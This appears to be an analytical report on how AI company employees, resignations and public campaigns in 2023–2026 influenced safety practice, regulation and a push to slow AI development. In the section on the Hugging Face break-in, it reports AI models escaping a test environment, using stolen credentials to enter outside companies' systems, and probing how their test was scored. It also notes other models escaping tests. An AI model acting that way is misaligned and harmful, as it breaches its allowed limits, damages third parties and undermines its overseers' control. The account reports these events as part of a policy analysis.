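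This also limits how much the laws help the careful companies. A minimum safety standard lets the leader in a race be more cautious only if it slows the weaker team. Publishing a framework and filing a report every three months slows xAI or Meta very little, so the laws have made it hardly any easier for Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause. To make that easier, a law would have to delay Anthropic's rivals, for example by barring them from using a model internally until outsiders had tested it.

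## Employees who pressed their own companies

New laws have mostly required what the leading AI companies already did. Employees can ask their own company for more, and it has reason to listen because it depends on a few researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. In June 2026, two of Google DeepMind's best-known scientists announced within days of each other that they were leaving, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI, and Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal to hire Shazeer and part of his start-up's team.

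Employees also see what a company does before the public hears about it, so people tend to believe their warnings. But much of their pay comes in shares, which may lose value if a rival gets ahead. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can say, and anyone who resigns loses access to information and influence over decisions.

The best-known campaigns had mixed results:

| Campaign | What staff wanted | How many took part | What the company did | Did it last? |
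|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage | About 4,000 signed a letter, about a dozen resigned | Let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons | Until February 2025 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The return of Sam Altman as chief executive | About 95% of staff | Reinstated him within five days | Yes |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | An end to exit agreements that barred criticism | At least one person refused to sign | Dropped them within a week of a press report | Apparently |
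| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | No use of their AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 | OpenAI signed a military contract, then reopened it. Google signed two months later | No clear win |
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | Distance from the super PAC Leading the Future | Unknown | Published a statement, and its president stopped donating | At least until October |

### The revolt that brought back Sam Altman

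OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* recounts that so many employees rushed to sign a petition for his return that Google Docs crashed. Employees could threaten to leave with little risk to themselves. Hetzner's *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (2023) reports that Microsoft had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted one and that the head of Salesforce offered to match their pay. The board gave in and brought Altman back. Three of the directors who had removed him lost their seats, and the new directors had a reputation for being friendlier to investors.

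This is the clearest case of staff overruling the people formally in charge. But they used this power to defeat the board, the one body legally bound to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares, valuing the company at about $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman. The board never publicly cited a safety dispute as its reason for firing Altman, so the signers weren't necessarily opposing caution. They did weaken a check on the chief executive, and some later regretted the results. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, describes how the staff's unity in November had broken down six months later.

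### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85 per cent of its wealth.

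On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in *Vox*. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, though Piper soon published company documents that allowed for it and carried his signature. Within a week OpenAI was releasing most former employees from their promise.

OpenAI had used these agreements for years and abandoned them within days of the article, so the publicity almost certainly caused the change. Kokotajlo's refusal mattered because Piper could name someone who had been willing to lose his shares. The concession cost OpenAI little money, since by Altman's account it had never cancelled anyone's shares. It freed people who knew the company well to criticise it, though it didn't make any model safer. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used.

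### Google after Project Maven

Google told its staff in 2018 that Project Maven was worth about $9 million, less than 0.01% of its yearly revenue, though managers hoped it would lead to much larger contracts. The Pentagon continued the project without Google, and the software company Palantir later became the main contractor. Employees changed what Google did but probably had little effect on how the military used AI.

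They also lost most of what they had won at Google. The Next Web reports that the company fired the leaders of the ethics team it had created after Maven, and in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its principles. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer who had resigned over Maven said that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also made employees more cautious.

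On Monday, April 27, 2026, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google signed a contract for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would achieve nothing. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

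Staff at DeepMind's British offices then tried a more formal approach, asking management to recognise two unions. Fortune (2026) reports that 98 per cent of the union members who voted had backed the bid. The staff want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries. British law can force an employer to recognise a union, but only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so recognition alone would not give staff a say over military contracts.

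### One letter to two companies

In February 2026, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Almost 400 of the first 450 signers worked at Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signers argued that the government could play the companies off against each other only if "none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of this problem, each firm does whatever it expects its rival to do.

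The letter did not keep the companies united. OpenAI reached its own agreement hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed (Fortune, 2026). Some OpenAI staff protested, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. A legal researcher told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass surveillance while Google's did not, although OpenAI had published only part of the text.

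Most of the known signers worked at Google, yet OpenAI conceded more. The most likely reason is that OpenAI also faced angry customers and heavy press coverage, whereas many people at Google didn't know about their company's deal, as a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Staff pressure probably helped at OpenAI, but the comparison suggests it wasn't enough by itself.

### Greg Brockman's donations

OpenAI's staff also objected to Leading the Future, the super PAC that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's connection to the PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten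 days later, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more "at this time". His message became public only in the autumn (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff, but the dates only partly support this. Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million and given half. The group expected the rest by the end of March, so the payment was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Employees may have complained earlier, or Brockman may have had his own doubts, since he said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

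Some other possible explanations came too late, because Brockman had already written to his colleagues in June. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the July break-in at Hugging Face and a September open letter by about a hundred Democratic campaign workers. News of the staff's gifts to a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, also broke only in July. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees had given more than $215,000, including $200,000 from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. If staff did cause Brockman to withhold $25 million, that was more than a hundred times what they gave. It may not have affected any election, though, because Leading the Future still had plenty of unspent money in October.

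Staff may have influenced OpenAI's own lobbying. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Transformer reports that after employees expressed disappointment, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. The timing suggests that staff influenced the decision but doesn't prove it. This could matter more for safety practice than the donation did, because a company's position on a bill can affect the rules for every developer.

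### Resignations that drew attention

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team that week. Eleven days after his post, the board created a safety committee that included CEO Sam Altman, perhaps partly in response. But Leike had complained that his team couldn't get enough computing power, and no public record shows that OpenAI's safety researchers got more because he left. He soon joined Anthropic, so his resignation did move a leading safety researcher to a company with higher safety ratings.

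Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Nothing suggests that one caused the other, but Sharma's warning didn't stop the company from loosening its policy. The warning's effect is also hard to trace because it didn't identify a particular decision that the company should have changed.

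Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Sharma's post drew about 1 million views in its first two days and that Leike's drew 6.1 million. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, though he made much the same argument. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres by September. Someone who resigns to be heard therefore has little control over the size of the audience.

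### Staying or leaving

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google's military contract before leaving, as he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He judged that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but that ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps only one. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons.

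Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. He found some signers by noting who had reacted with a heart to his messages on an internal channel. He also persuaded Dean to sign a court submission that backed Anthropic against the Pentagon. He sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, but the senior staff never replied. Google signed the contract, and Turner left on June 9.

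Dean left on August 5, even though Pichai had tried to keep him. Nobody has said publicly that he left because of the contract, which was by then over three months old. A threat to leave can influence a decision only before the company makes it. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would have included some binding limits, but Google could have heard the threat and signed anyway.

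In a shorter essay, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner criticises people who stay at a company to steer it from inside. He asks when they could ever get a binding term if they couldn't get one in this contract. He adds that people who sign a pledge and then stay when the company breaks it teach everyone to ignore their next pledge. Hassabis had argued that he needed a seat at the table to help decide safety questions when they arose. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. He also thinks his own campaign may have made the Pentagon hesitate, though this effect would be small and invisible to outsiders.

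Turner's conclusion fits Google better than OpenAI. Employees who stayed at OpenAI got a public statement within weeks of asking for it, and one of them, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that he and his colleagues could now show it to congressional staff. Current employees can also confirm what a departing colleague says. Three safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's account, which made it harder to dismiss.

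Leaving lets a person speak more freely and stop contributing to work they think is wrong. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned over military contracts in October, had already stopped working for a time in April by combining sick leave with holiday. In her farewell letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A Google director had resigned over the same contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). The contracts remained in force, but Fortune (2026) lists the fight over defence work among the reasons for low morale at DeepMind, alongside delayed models and other departures, so the contracts may have hurt Google in ways that could affect its next decision.

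Some employees lose more than others by leaving. Turner was unemployed when he wrote his essays, while Leike had another senior job within two weeks. People who stay keep their income and influence, but may have to work on things they oppose. If a cautious employee leaves, the company may hire a replacement who is less likely to object. Staying makes most sense for an employee who has a specific request and some evidence that managers will listen. Once managers have refused the request that matters most to that employee, the employee has much less to lose by leaving.

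### Protecting whistleblowers

A third option is to stay and report a danger to someone outside the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to allow this. They noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were legal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signers gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The lack of detail weakened their case, though confidentiality agreements may have kept them from saying more.

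California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. It doesn't cover someone who goes to a newspaper, which is how the exit agreements became public.

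Research on corporate fraud suggests that protection from dismissal is not enough. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed 17 per cent of cases. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or were given different duties. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap is large enough to suggest that rewards help, though health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to notice.

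Whistleblower rewards would be harder to design for AI. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent award, the most the US financial regulator pays, would be $300,000. Many senior researchers have far more than that in company stock. Confidence that an official will act on the report might be a stronger reason to speak. An employee with a safe way to report might have told California months earlier about the incidents that, by the state's account, OpenAI had not made public.

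### Cheap demands and the pace of development

Staff have mostly won things that cost the company little. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 20 researchers threaten to leave, each departure would cost the company $50 million in lost work, and managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the researchers mean it. Then

expected loss = 0.3 × 20 × $50 million = $300 million.

The company should agree if the demand costs $25 million. If the researchers want it to hold back a model for six months, at a cost of $5 billion, the threat is far too weak, because even if managers were certain that all 20 would leave, the loss would be only $1 billion. About a hundred researchers would have to make the threat, and managers would have to believe that all of them would leave. The company's rivals would probably hire most of them to work on competing models.

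None of the campaigns in the table made a company delay a model or run more demanding tests. OpenAI's partial pause after the break-in at Hugging Face could be an exception, but nobody outside the company knows who asked for it. Staff power may also be declining. The engineer who left over Maven told Nolan that companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers, and Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* makes a similar argument. If AI systems take over more of the research, a walkout will hurt a company less.

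In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a letter to the US government about pacing AI development. Appealing to a government avoids the main weakness of pressing one employer, because a government can slow every company at once.

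## The 2026 campaign to slow AI development

Within two months of the employees' letter, the heads of three frontier companies were saying that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI. They spoke out within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, which makes him look like the cause. But a good deal had already happened by then:

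| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a way to pause AI development worldwide |
| June 10 | Amodei says governments should be able to block dangerous AI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face, and soon says it has paused some training |
| July 28 | Employees publish the letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August 4 | AI companies agree to let the US government review frontier models |
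| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 6 | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns against scaling at full speed for much longer |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes a plan for slowing down, and Altman promises to match its first step |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that METR staff are getting employee-like access |
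| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |
| November 30 | Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on AI capability |
| December 3 | The White House publishes deadlines for hiring outside auditors |
| December 4 | Anthropic responds to OpenAI's proposal |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they found an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan says they were looking for the test answers, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*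 reports that they also got into a second company, Modal Labs.

The break-in was a focusing event like the thalidomide near miss. It was sudden and easy to describe, and it did little damage. It also had a victim outside OpenAI, Hugging Face, which caught the intruders and reported them to law enforcement days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Companies can more easily hide internal accidents, and California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its own.

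OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped from tests, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart. Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

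These are among the year's clearest changes in practice, and they came within days, seven weeks before Coxon resigned. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training it paused or for how long. It released GPT-6 Astra 44 days after disclosing the break-in, so much of its work evidently continued during the pause.

The break-in also gave politicians an example to cite. On September 3, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They already had laws to extend, much as Kefauver already had a drug bill.

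### What the July letter asked for

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and puts the number of signers at 1,224. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. These shares are much smaller than the 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023, but the signers include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

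The letter is about AI systems taking over AI research, which Anthropic had written about in June. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the text does not mention the break-in. The organisers had most likely begun before the disclosure, because getting senior people at several rival companies to agree on a text probably took longer than a week. The break-in probably brought them more signatures and attention.

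Unlike the staff campaigns at Google and OpenAI, this letter also didn't put its signers in opposition to their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The companies gave up nothing at the time by endorsing it, since the request went to the government and concerned preparations for a slowdown that might never happen.

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research organisation that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He wrote that readers would take its phrase about time to "address emerging risks" to refer to models hacking companies, while many of the signers meant something closer to human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it had to be, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signers. The ambiguity also meant that each signer committed to less.

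### Why so many people saw Coxon's post

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises his complaint: the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they faced. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Curi and Caputo that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would have to.

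The post revealed no particular misconduct, and Forlini (2026) complained that it didn't tell people what to do either. It still reached more than 100 million people overnight. By September 13 it had 169 million views, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 and well over a hundred times as many as Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026.

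Anger over data centres had already made people receptive to the campaign. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 per cent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Three separate polling efforts found that public opinion turned in February and March, so Sharma posted just as the shift was starting.

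But people who object to a data centre are mostly thinking about their bills and their town, while Coxon wrote about extinction, the danger that came last in the British and American message tests. The results don't conflict, because viewing a post takes much less effort than signing a petition, but they do suggest that anger over data centres isn't the whole explanation.

The blogger paddo gives more weight to Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Coxon had also prepared his launch. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy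 shared it within 15 minutes. On the same day, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

All of these differed between February and September, so comparing Coxon's post with Sharma's can't show which of them mattered most.

Lichtenberg also draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of the availability cascade. People judge a claim partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim seems more plausible when many people repeat it, which leads more people to repeat it. Someone might hear Coxon's warning from a friend, a newspaper and a senator and take these as three reasons to believe it, although all three got it from the same thread. A cascade can spread a true claim as readily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right or that most people who saw the post agreed with him.

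Hubinger's reply is better evidence, because he had first-hand knowledge of Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, called the insiders' replies a preference cascade, in which people say openly what they already believed once others have gone first. The replies showed the public that fear of extinction was common among senior researchers, but not that it was justified, and Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate.

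### What the resignation caused

Coxon can't have caused anything that happened before September 8, including OpenAI's pause, the July letter, the government's review framework and Pachocki's essay. He also can't have caused Anthropic's shift toward supporting government control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had already argued in June that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Coxon didn't claim otherwise. In his thread, which Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length, he said that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between American companies more viable.

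Some later events are plainly due to him. Hubinger and his colleagues were replying to him. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, but paddo says Sanders was already drafting it.

The cause of Amodei's September 12 plan is harder to identify. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, and that democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within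 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Neither reason involved Coxon, but the next day, according to paddo, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Process tracing asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if Coxon had affected the date of Amodei's essay, and how likely if he hadn't. The numbers here are guesses, to show how the reasoning works. Start with a 30 per cent chance that he did. If he did, a reply within the week was 80 per cent likely. If Amodei was going to publish at some point in those five weeks anyway, the chance of its falling in that particular week was 20 per cent. The reasons Amodei gave count the other way. He might have left Coxon out half the time if he was responding to him, and 90 per cent of the time if he wasn't. Then

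starting odds: 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43

after the timing: 0.43 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.7

after the reasons: 1.7 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) = 0.95.

Odds of 0.95 to 1 mean a chance of about 49 per cent that Coxon had an influence. The timing makes this influence more likely, but the stated reasons partly offset that, so a fair observer should be unsure. Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei had also all watched the same break-in and the same jump in capability, which could be a common cause of what they did.

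Coxon had even less influence on the plan's content than on its date. He had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The detailed proposal for offices, badges and laptops for METR staff also probably took more than four days to prepare. Drafts of the essay or August messages between Anthropic and METR would settle the question, but neither organisation has published any.

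The link to the White House Accord is weaker still. President Trump had ordered officials in June to create a framework for reviewing frontier models, and the companies accepted it in August, though Fortune (2026) reports that the government wouldn't publish it. The warnings did not persuade Trump, who called them a "HOAX" designed to help China. The Accord did add outside audits, close to what Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier, but legislators had been proposing compulsory audits since at least 2024, when California's SB 1047 included them.

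Coxon probably made fear of extinction a national news story for several weeks and drew unusually frank statements from people still working at the companies. Coxon may also have brought some announcements forward by days or weeks. That is a lot for a 27-year-old with four months at the company, but much less than causing the change of direction.

### From statements to practice

| Kind of result | What happened | Could Coxon have caused it? |
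|---|---|---|
| Statements | Anthropic researchers confirm their fears, and chief executives call for slowing down | Yes for the researchers, perhaps the timing for the executives |
| Promises | Embedded evaluators, the White House Accord, the December deadlines | Perhaps some of the timing |
| Changed practice | Additional monitoring after the summer's escapes | No |
| Changed practice | Outside evaluators at work inside Anthropic, and agreements for them at OpenAI | Perhaps the timing |
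| Slower development | OpenAI's partial pause in training | No |

Embedded evaluators are the most concrete result of the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced access similar to an employee's for six METR staff and likened them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

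Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners have influence because the law puts them in banks and backs them with fines. Without that, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He asks who will pay them, and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company staff beside them will soon apply to join the company. METR's refusal of payment addresses part of this, but not the concern about job offers. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. That is legally correct, but expelling METR would bring Anthropic bad publicity, especially now that it has made the promise so prominently.

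Altman's quick promise to follow Anthropic fits Amodei's theory of a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in those practices. That would make competition for scarce researchers a lever for safety. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them. He also thinks a company that leads by example has to stay near the front, which speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

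### The Accord and the federal bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. It covers controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

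The Accord contained no dates until December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, as the word "hire" suggests, the arrangement will be the same one that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

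Still, outsiders can check these promises. On January 1, anyone can ask who the auditor is. The companies made no comparable promise about how fast they develop AI.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by December 4. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

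| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

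The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and Altman say they want, and it would give embedded evaluators the legal backing that Karpf thinks they need. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei expects a dangerous swarm to become possible.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, was weaker. Safety advocates objected that it would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and that it would override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should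 mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The sequence of events suggests that critics got Anthropic to change a draft it was showing to Congress, though they may simply have held the company to its 2025 position against overriding state laws. They could do this only because somebody leaked the draft.

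### Whether development slowed

The leading companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. By early December, OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra and Google offered Gemini 4.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that released a model in November had probably done much of the work on it before September, so a real slowdown might not show in releases until well into 2027. Amodei also defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and never promised fewer models. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards the legislation he proposed in November, which includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But "enough time" has no set length, so a company could break a promise to take it without anyone being able to tell.

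Officials had caused more definite delays in the early summer. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks, Nolan reports, and the government made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures kept models from customers but did not stop the companies from training new ones. The administration that imposed them rejects the idea of a slowdown, and it acted well before the executives made their appeals.

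### Warnings and self-interest

Alex Bores, who had criticised OpenAI's lobbying against compulsory outside audits, doubted the companies' sincerity. According to Axios, he wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI's Dean Ball replied that OpenAI and other companies had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, and that OpenAI was working on one.

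Other critics noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts thought the two companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race, and that Anthropic would revise any part that hindered it.

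Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. It had also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That decision is hard to explain if the warnings were only a way to sell shares, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

A company's support for a limit on the speed of AI development is weak evidence of its motives. Whoever is ahead when a limit takes effect is likely to stay ahead, so a leading company has a selfish reason to ask for one as well as an honest one. Actions against a company's own interests are better evidence. A self-interested company can be expected to support rules it already meets, resist rules that would cost it more than its rivals, and lose interest once it has sold its shares. Anthropic's leaked bill and OpenAI's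 lobbying against audits fit that description, but Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms does not.

Self-interest would not make the promises worthless. DuPont had a commercial reason to support limits on CFCs, and the limits worked because governments wrote them into a treaty that DuPont couldn't revise.

### How to measure a limit

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would measure ability by perplexity, which Pachocki suggested.

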